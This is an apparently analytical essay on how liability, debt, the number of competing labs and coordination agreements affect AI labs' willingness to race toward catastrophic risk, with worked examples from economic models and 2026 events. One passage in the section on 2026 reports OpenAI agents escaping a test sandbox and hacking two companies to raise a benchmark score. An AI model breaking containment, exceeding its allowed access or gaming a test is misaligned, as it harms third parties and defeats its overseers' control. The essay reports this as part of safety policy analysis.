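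Suppose a lab worth $50 billion has a 3% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and a $1 billion precaution would reduce that chance to 2%. The precaution would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm, five times its cost. But the lab can lose no more than $50 billion, so the precaution would save the lab an expected $500 million, only half its cost.

The outcome depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so the lab in the example would skip the precaution. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. If the law requires the precaution, the lab would take it, because doing so costs $1 billion and removes the liability, while skipping it carries an expected payment of $1.5 billion (3% of $50 billion).

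Shavell concludes that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite conclusion for precautions that cost money rather than effort, so which liability rule gives the stronger reason depends on the details of the economic model. A negligence rule also requires a court to know what precautions a lab should have taken, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

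Insurance could make a lab bear more of the cost of a disaster, but a lab that couldn't pay for one has less reason to buy it. In Shavell's first example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that the person would otherwise never have had to pay for. Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance, and Shavell (2005) analyses both remedies. Insurance works best if the insurer can see how careful a company is and charge a careless one more. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers much more easily than whether a lab has tested a model well.

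A large lab has more to lose than a small one. In the example, a lab worth $200 billion would save $2 billion by taking the precaution, so it would do so even under strict liability. By this measure, Anthropic's valuation gives it a reason to avoid quite large disasters. But much of a lab's value is the profit investors expect later, and a disaster could destroy that before the victims collect anything. Secured lenders usually collect before victims, and victims can't seize chips that the lab only leases. Two labs that have spent the same amount on development may therefore have very different amounts at stake.

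### A lab with little left to lose

Debt can give the owners of a struggling company a reason to gamble. Suppose a lab owes $25 billion next year. If it finishes testing its new model, the company will be worth $24 billion, which will all go to the lenders and leave the owners with nothing. If it releases the model now, the company is equally likely to be worth $34 billion or $4 billion. Releasing now lowers the company's average value to $19 billion, but it gives the owners an even chance of keeping $9 billion. If the gamble fails, the lenders and anyone the model harms bear the loss.

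Lenders can anticipate this and restrict the company, but they will mainly protect their own money. Anthropic has enough cash and credit to be far from this situation, but a smaller lab that has fallen behind could be much closer.

A lab can also stop caring about its reputation because it expects to win. Klein and Leffler show that the bond fails if everyone knows when the company will make its last sale. The company has no reason to keep its promise in the last period, so customers won't pay extra for quality then. With no future premium to protect, it has no reason to keep its promise in the period before either, and so on back to the first. The bond can survive if the end date is uncertain. But a lab that believes its next model will give it a decisive lead may think it won't need its customers' trust after that.

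## Does the number of competing labs change how much risk they take?

A disaster caused by one AI lab could put other labs out of business, even if they made no mistakes. Each lab's development therefore creates a shared hazard, a risk that every lab bears. Drug research offers little guidance, because a dangerous drug hurts its maker and often sends customers to competitors. There has also been no AI disaster on that scale to study, so economists have relied on formal models. Most of these imply that more labs take more risk. A few imply the opposite because they make different assumptions.

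### A close second

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), is the starting point for much of this work. In its model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that there is no disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, points out that a team may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a team thinks losing is compared with a disaster, from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it thinks losing is just as bad.

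Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, the best team leads the second by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.5. The leader is sure to win only at 0.3 or below, so it chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. The second team could still win with a safety level below 0.3, but it does better by letting the safer team win.

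With more teams, the leader usually has a closer rival. If abilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is 1/(*N* + 1) for *N* teams, which is a third for two teams and a fifth for four. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to four therefore raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 80%. If abilities vary more widely, the best team usually has a larger lead and can give up more of that lead for safety.

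Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so, as Fudenberg and Koh note, the model doesn't cover what happens when labs observe one another and respond. This limits how far the finding supports keeping labs' capabilities secret.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

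In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed.

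To see why, consider a simple contest in which each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. If one of two equal firms becomes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% of its previous value. With four equal firms, the chance rises by about 0.75%, because rivals account for more of the total speed. The extra speed makes the firm's AI more dangerous if it wins, and that added danger doesn't fall when there are more rivals. With more rivals, each firm therefore chooses more speed and less safety.

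Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, the number of firms below which they expect to gain from AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that destroys each firm's existing $50 billion business. Otherwise, the winner gains $100 billion and the others gain nothing. With *N* equal firms, each firm's expected gain from AGI is 60/*N* − 20 billion dollars. That is a gain of $10 billion with two firms, nothing with three and a loss of $5 billion with four.

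All four firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that left would still face the risk its rivals create, so it would expect to lose $20 billion instead of $5 billion. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms will suffer from a disaster whether or not they compete, so they may as well try to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about when firms deploy AI. It identifies a "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. It also argues that liability could still deter them, because the same fault could cause either a disaster small enough for courts to punish or one so large that no courts survive, and the leading firm can't tell which it will be. This partly addresses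 the problem of damage greater than a company can pay for, but only if the smaller disasters are likely enough and expensive enough to deter the firm.

More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can make firms safer when the market is below the critical size and more dangerous when it is above it. Suppose extra chips for everyone cut the expected wait for the race to end from ten years to five. At a discount rate of 10%, the two firms' expected gain of $10 billion each is then worth $6.2 billion today instead of $3.9 billion, so each has less reason to sacrifice safety to win immediately. The four firms' expected loss of $5 billion each grows from $1.9 billion to $3.1 billion in today's money, which makes waiting worse for them and each more eager to win.

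These results depend on the assumption that adding a firm doesn't add resources. In practice, a new lab usually brings new investors' money, though when chips are scarce it also takes some chips that other labs would have bought. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also have each firm choose only once, as Armstrong and colleagues do, so no firm can slow down and wait to see whether its rivals follow.

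An earlier paper by one of the three economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), reached nearly the opposite result. In its model, players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the group less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its own choice. Adding a lab that cares little about disaster could therefore be much worse than adding a typical one.

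### How far two labs go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that observe and respond to each other. Each keeps improving its own technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of disaster depends on whichever firm's technology is more advanced, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

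If each firm immediately sees when the other stops advancing its technology, both will eventually stop. Neither goes past the point where a firm tied with its rival would stop even if it expected the rival to advance no further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

One example shows how much competition changes the technology level at which firms stop. The market's value to a firm grows with the firm's technology at a continuous rate of 0.3, or about 35% per unit, and a firm one unit ahead has about 2.7 times its rival's share. When the two firms are tied, the proportional gain from a little more technology is 0.3 + 1/2 = 0.8, where the 1/2 comes from taking the rival's customers. The hazard at technology level *t* is 0.2 × *e*<sup>0.4*t*</sup>. The two firms stop at a level of about 3.5, where the hazard reaches 0.8.

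Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two firms. With *N* equal firms dividing the market in the same way, the gain at a tie is 0.3 + (1 − 1/*N*). A firm with no rivals would stop at a level of about 1.0, compared with 3.5 for two firms and 4.1 for four. In this example, adding a second firm therefore raises the level far more than adding a third and fourth combined.

Stopping is harder when each firm is slow to detect that the other has stopped. The first firm to stop loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. If detection is fast enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat too far. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

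Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. If a firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, it races until disaster. If it is fairly confident that the rival is rational, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end. In that case, faster detection can make the outcome worse before making it better, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

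### When labs race and when they pace themselves

A real lab can slow down for a few months and speed up again, and the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for this. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

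A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safety limit. If both advance with the limit, their profits grow at *g*(α − β). With a discount rate of *r*, each dollar of current profit flow is then worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at α − β, but a constant disaster hazard λ works like an additional discount rate. The value is

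1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Racing is worth more than permanent pacing if λ is less than (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm can guarantee itself the value of racing whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing can't last below this cutoff.

The calculation changes if the rival will race regardless. A leader that slows to the safety limit then gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth but avoids the hazard, λ, for a while. Always racing is therefore not an equilibrium when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard rise with distance above the limit, replacing λ with an average called the effective hazard.

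With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race; permanent pacing fails |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either race or pace |
| Above 1 | Pace; racing at all times fails |

A more dangerous technology can therefore lead to safer behaviour, as long as the firms understand the danger and expect to suffer from it. Faster safety research also makes pacing more likely, because firms give up less growth by staying within the limit. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

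In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345. (The model's unit of time is arbitrary, so these rates aren't annual.) But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it would rather race too, even though both firms would prefer to pace together.

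The two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing. The threat works less well if labs can hide what they have developed. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a delay *L*, a firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the following values.

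| Delay before the rival finds out | Value of secretly racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing holds if the detection delay is at most about 0.61. It can hold with any delay when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but it fails even with immediate detection when the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

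Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. In the earlier model, more information increases the risk because teams choose only once and can use information about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. Labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reward restraint and respond to cheating. Frontier labs observe one another repeatedly, so their model is the better guide on this point. It has only two firms, though, so it doesn't show how much harder pacing would be with four labs.

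### How much danger must a month's delay avoid?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) varies the number of labs in a model of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Of its compute, 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety research accumulates.

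Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard, which is monthly risk added up over the takeoff period. If *V* is 5%, the delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.05. The probability of disaster is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the cumulative hazard, so the same reduction in *H* lowers the probability less when *H* is high.

Suppose one of *N* equal labs considers arriving a month later. In the basic version of the model, each lab creates 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by *V*/*N*. But the lab also receives its payoff a month later, which reduces the payoff's value by a fraction *r*.

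The delay also lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*<sup>κ</sup>, so κ measures how decisive an early arrival is. For a lab with a 1/*N* chance of winning, a month's delay lowers that chance by about κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). The lab also has a business worth *B* that it keeps whether or not it wins, so its expected payoff is Π/*N* + *B*. The expected loss of prize money, as a fraction of that payoff, is

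κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*).

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle, which is how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept the delay. When the hurdle is higher, labs normally develop faster and take more risk.

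A rule that slows every lab equally has a much lower hurdle because it reduces the whole hazard, and the labs as a group lose only *r* from the month's delay, since one of them still wins the prize.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% a month, and Π at three times *B*. The prize's share is then 0.6 with two labs, 0.5 with three and about 0.43 with four. The hurdle for two labs is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0% a month.

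| | Discounting part, *Nr* (%) | Contest part, κ(*N* − 1)π (%) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Three labs | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four labs | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

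As the number of labs rises, the discounting part grows because each lab counts a smaller share of the danger it creates. The contest part also grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from, although the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value.

Labs develop this fast only because they both compete for the prize and ignore some of the danger from their own research. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win, three labs would spend 0.33% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would spend 3.1%, and the chance of disaster would be 33%. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs three times the safety benefit to give up the same chance of winning as a lab that counts all of it.

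### Where Gan's risk figures come from

The table shows what follows from Gan's assumptions and is not a forecast of the actual danger. He takes the 18-month takeoff period and the 75% chance of disaster from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He also assumes that three racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The 8.3% hurdle for three labs therefore follows partly from this assumption. The model is more informative about how the hurdle changes with the number of labs, although that also depends on the assumed size of the prize.

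Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of disaster. The hurdle for three racing labs is then 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of disaster to 3.8%. The labs still move too fast for their joint interest, but the difference in risk between racing and following a common rule is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

If the chance of disaster is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose 50% research. They would go faster than that even if arriving early had no effect on who won, because the danger is too small to restrain them. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these aren't for an 18-month takeoff, which could be more dangerous than slower progress. Someone who accepts such a figure for a fast takeoff still can't use Gan's model to attribute most of the racing to the contest.

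The model also leaves out income from customers. Its labs care only about what they have at the end, so they can't slow research to serve more customers this year or release an AI system early because a bill is due. Each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, whereas real labs can react to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### Cases where more labs don't race harder

Gan's hurdle rises with the number of labs partly because Gan assumes that, if every lab spends the same share on research, the industry's total hazard is the same with two labs as with five. This implies that each lab's research becomes less dangerous as others enter, which is hard to believe if every lab runs its own risky experiments.

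Gan also considers labs that each add a fixed amount of danger, set at a third of the three-lab total. The hurdle becomes

3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

With the same inputs, this is about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. With five labs, each would race no harder than with two, because the prize has become a small part of what each stands to lose. The total danger still rises because more labs are running dangerous research. Gan's other results imply a 50–60% chance of disaster with two labs and an 83–90% chance with five.

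The truth may lie between the two assumptions. If labs train similar models in similar ways, a fault that would cause a disaster at one may well exist at the others, so an additional lab adds less danger than the first. The risks of model theft and of accidents during experiments are more independent across labs, so an additional lab adds more to those risks.

Labs can also reach a limit on how much of their compute they spend on capability research. In the basic version, four labs already spend 95% on it and the remaining 5% on safety, so a fifth lab can't make them go faster.

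If every lab immediately published all its findings on capability, the number of labs would not affect the hurdle. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would count the full danger and slow to the pace of the common rule. Labs would have a reason to race again if they waited months to release a model's weights or kept their best methods private. Published findings would also help foreign developers, whom the model leaves out.

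The number of labs affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals do so after a small slowdown only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where Π is the prize and *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but with four the prize would have to be more than eight times *B*. Gan assumes it is three times *B*, which would give rivals a reason to speed up. In the basic version of the model they can't, because they are already at the 95% limit.

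The three-lab case looks somewhat better after a large slowdown. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the common rule would achieve. Requiring more safety research also helps, but labs partly cancel the benefit by racing harder. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of disaster would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, not to slow the race.

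### Fewer labs in a fiercer contest

All these models take the number of labs as given and leave out the entry cost a lab has to recover, so they cannot directly show how high development costs affect risk. Combining Gan's hurdle with the free-entry formula used earlier illustrates how the two effects might work together, but no one has tested the combination.

Suppose the fixed cost of developing a frontier model quadruples while the market stays the same size, and the number of labs falls from four to two. If nothing else changes, Gan's hurdle falls from 10.6% to 5.0% a month, and the higher fixed cost reduces the chance of disaster from 81% to 53%.

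But the same costs could make an early arrival more decisive. When the next model costs four times as much, a lab that arrives late may be unable to raise the money for another attempt. In Gan's basic case, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If κ doubles, it multiplies them by about 6, and the hurdle for two labs becomes

2 × 0.25 + 15 × 1 × 0.6 = 9.5% a month.

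That is almost as high as for four labs in the less decisive contest. Gan's other results imply that two labs with this hurdle would face a chance of disaster of about 80%. The contest would have to become about 2.25 times as decisive to cancel the whole reduction in the hurdle.

| | Hurdle (% a month) |
|---|---|
| Four labs | 10.6 |
| Two labs, same contest | 5.0 |
| Two labs, contest twice as decisive | 9.5 |

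Nobody has measured κ for AI labs. The commercial record so far suggests that arriving early isn't very decisive, since OpenAI lost its lead in revenue and the lab with the best model has changed several times. That could change if a takeoff gave one lab a decisive lead.

The hurdle correctly excludes money a lab has already spent, but money it still owes can matter because it reduces *B*, the value the lab would keep without winning. With two labs, if debts halved *B* for both and the prize stayed the same, π would rise from 0.6 to 0.75 and the hurdle from 5.0% to 6.1% a month. How a lab pays for development could therefore affect how hard it races, even if the total cost is the same.

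### The price of compute

Development costs can also affect risk through the price of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In this model, when the competitors are alike, a higher price makes them safer only if performance grows faster with compute than safety does.

Suppose doubling the compute improves performance by 50% and safety by 20%. If a price rise makes every lab buy half as much compute, performance falls by a third and safety by only a sixth. The labs end up with weaker models and nearly as much protection, so the risk falls. If the percentages were swapped, safety would fall by a third and performance by only a sixth, and more expensive compute could make a disaster more likely.

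A higher price could also force some labs out of the market. The remaining labs might then race less, as in Gan's two-lab case, or compete for a prize that had become more decisive. Jensen and colleagues hold the number of competitors fixed, so their result covers only how the price affects labs that stay.

They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as desired. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lab that is far enough ahead can be careful and still win. But a subsidy too small to secure that lead may only help the lab race, and one large enough to secure it gives a single company a great deal of power.

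## Would fewer labs find it easier to agree on safety?

Two labs would probably find it easier than four to keep an agreement to slow down. But the terms matter just as much, because companies with few rivals have also used agreements to hold back cleaner products.

### Catching a cheat

The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that an agreement among rivals lasts only if they can catch anyone who breaks it. Companies that agree on a high price all gain as long as everyone keeps to it, but each can gain more by secretly charging a little less.

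A company often can't see its rivals' prices, so it has to infer a secret price cut from the customers it loses. Suppose each company has 100 customers, about 10 of whom leave in an ordinary month, and one company secretly cuts its price and attracts 12 extra customers. If it has one rival, that rival loses about 22 customers, which would almost never happen by chance. If it has three, each loses about 14, and a company will lose at least that many by chance about one month in eight. The three would have to pool their figures to be reasonably sure that someone had cheated. Stigler thought cheating was easiest to detect when a government buys by sealed bid and then publishes every offer.

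Later economists worked out how the number of companies interacts with the speed of detection. Suppose *N* equal companies share a profit of *M* per period. A cheat takes all of *M* until the others notice at the end of the period, and after that nobody earns anything. Let *d* be what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. Keeping the agreement is worth *M*/(*N*(1 − *d*)) and cheating is worth *M*, so the agreement holds if

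*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

To keep an agreement, two companies need a *d* of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and four need 0.75. A company that may not be around to collect its future profits has a low *d*. For example, a lab might have a 60% chance of staying competitive for another six months and a discount rate of 11% a year. If its rivals need six months to notice cheating, *d* is 0.57, so two labs can keep an agreement but three can't. If they need only three months, *d* is about 0.75, and four labs can barely keep one. In this example, halving the detection time helps as much as halving the number of labs.

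Laboratory experiments suggest that the number of companies strongly affects whether they collude when they can't talk to each other. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), people acted as companies choosing how much to produce, in markets of two, three, four and five. Some pairs held their output down to keep the price up. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for companies that each maximize their own profit. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced so much that they made almost no profit.

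The larger groups failed even though they had more to gain from acting together. Suppose the price is $100 minus the number of units sold, and each unit costs $1 to make. Companies acting together would earn a total of about $2,450. Two companies acting separately would earn $2,178 between them, and four would earn $1,568.

In a later experiment, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that groups allowed to communicate made higher profits whatever the number of companies, and that medium-sized groups gained the most. Communication might therefore help four labs keep an agreement that they couldn't keep without it.

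A safety agreement has one advantage over a price agreement, which is that a lab that slows down also lowers its own risk of a shared disaster. This is why labs in some of the pacing models described earlier can hold back without a contract. But if cheating could give one lab a decisive lead, the others could not punish it afterwards, even if they noticed quickly.

### How well the AI industry fits

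The frontier has three or four labs, about the number at which cooperation disappeared in the experiments without communication. Outsiders can see which models a lab releases but can't easily see what it is training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every frontier lab give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could notice a forbidden training run within weeks, long before the finished model was released.

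Rivals could respond quickly to cheating, since a lab that has paused still has its chips and can restart within days. But they couldn't take back what the cheating lab had already learned. Three months of secret research might be worth more to a lab than three months of secret price cuts, because the research also speeds up its later work.

The labs also differ in how much a pause would hurt them. A ban on new large training runs would hurt a lab about to start one far more than a lab that has just finished one. The leading lab would prefer to pause while it is ahead, and the others would prefer to catch up first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. This gives the other labs a reason to ask for different terms, even if the proposal was sincere.

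Payment commitments widen these differences. Anthropic has committed to pay about $8 billion every six weeks in the year to September 2027, and pausing training wouldn't reduce those payments. While compute is scarce, it can use the chips to serve customers instead, so a pause may cost it fairly little. If it had more chips than its customers needed, it would be paying for idle machines and would need a better model to attract new business. Google could pay for a pause out of its advertising revenue. An agreement that all the labs can afford today could therefore become much harder for some to afford if demand fell.

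Developers outside a safety agreement are its weakest point. They can catch up during a pause, much as a company outside a price agreement can undercut its members and take their customers. Moonshot, for example, is only months behind the leading closed models. If the American labs are nine months ahead of the Chinese ones, a six-month pause by all the American labs could shrink the lead to three. It would shrink by less if the Chinese labs depend on copying American models, because they would have fewer new ones to copy. Merging two American labs would reduce the number of parties to an agreement by one, but Moonshot would still be outside it.

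### Vaccines and car exhaust

On September 8, 2020, the chief executives of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly promised to apply for approval only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election in November, and many people feared that the FDA would come under pressure to approve one without enough evidence. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech reported trial results on November 9, six days after the election, and applied on November 20.

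The promise was easy to keep. The FDA already expected phase 3 evidence, so the companies gave up little, and everyone would have known if one of them had applied without it. They also all needed public trust, since one bad vaccine could have put people off the others. The promise didn't bind outsiders such as Russia, which had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before any phase 3 results.

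The nine companies kept racing to finish their trials. The closest equivalent for AI would be a promise not to release a model until it had passed certain published tests. Labs would give up more by promising to do research more slowly, and that promise would be harder to check.

Car makers have used agreements in the opposite way. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing devices that reduce smog. They had agreed to share the patents without royalties. A company that has to share every invention, and can't install it before its rivals do, has little reason to invent anything. The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to make such agreements again.

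Outsiders had already weakened the arrangement. The car makers had said they couldn't fit exhaust controls in California before the 1967 models. In 1964, the state approved devices from independent suppliers, which made exhaust controls mandatory on the 1966 models. The car makers then found they could fit their own devices in time.

The European Commission found a similar agreement among German car makers. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen discussed a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should go between refills. Larger tanks would have allowed cleaner exhaust than the law required. The Commission said the companies had the technology to exceed the legal standard but avoided competing on it. In July 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because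 it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission didn't object to everything the car makers had done together. For example, it told them they could lawfully standardise the opening for filling the AdBlue tank.

In both car cases, a few companies coordinated for years, but their agreements saved them money and harmed people who breathed the exhaust. The vaccine makers' customers were the people at risk, and they were watching closely. AI resembles car exhaust because much of the harm could fall on people who aren't the labs' customers. Three labs that wanted to save money might agree that none of them would spend more than a month testing a model. They could call this a common safety standard, and the agreement would be easier to keep with so few labs.

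### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped word the petition.

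On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses show that a frontier lab can stop for a week or two without waiting for its rivals. But each time OpenAI had a specific fault to fix before restarting, whereas a lab that pauses because of what a future model might do has no obvious point at which to resume.

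Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, between the two pauses. The first step it proposes is the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The third is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting progress, and suggests that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

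Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that a slowdown would reduce the value of a subscription. The complaint cites the exchange on September 12 and the petition in July as evidence.

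The plaintiffs' case depends on whether the public statements amount to an agreement, because the plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own or to labs asking the government for regulation. US courts don't usually infer an agreement just because rivals act alike. In those statements, four executives praised an idea but didn't settle who would slow down, when or by how much. Private messages that fill in those details would make the case much stronger.

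President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of its board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards.

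The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignores it mainly risks embarrassment. It also leaves out Chinese developers and Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The regular meetings may be its most useful part, since the labs can use them to agree on what counts as an adequate test.

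On November 30, Anthropic announced a slowdown of its own. It had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the delay "very substantial" because US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

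The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had.

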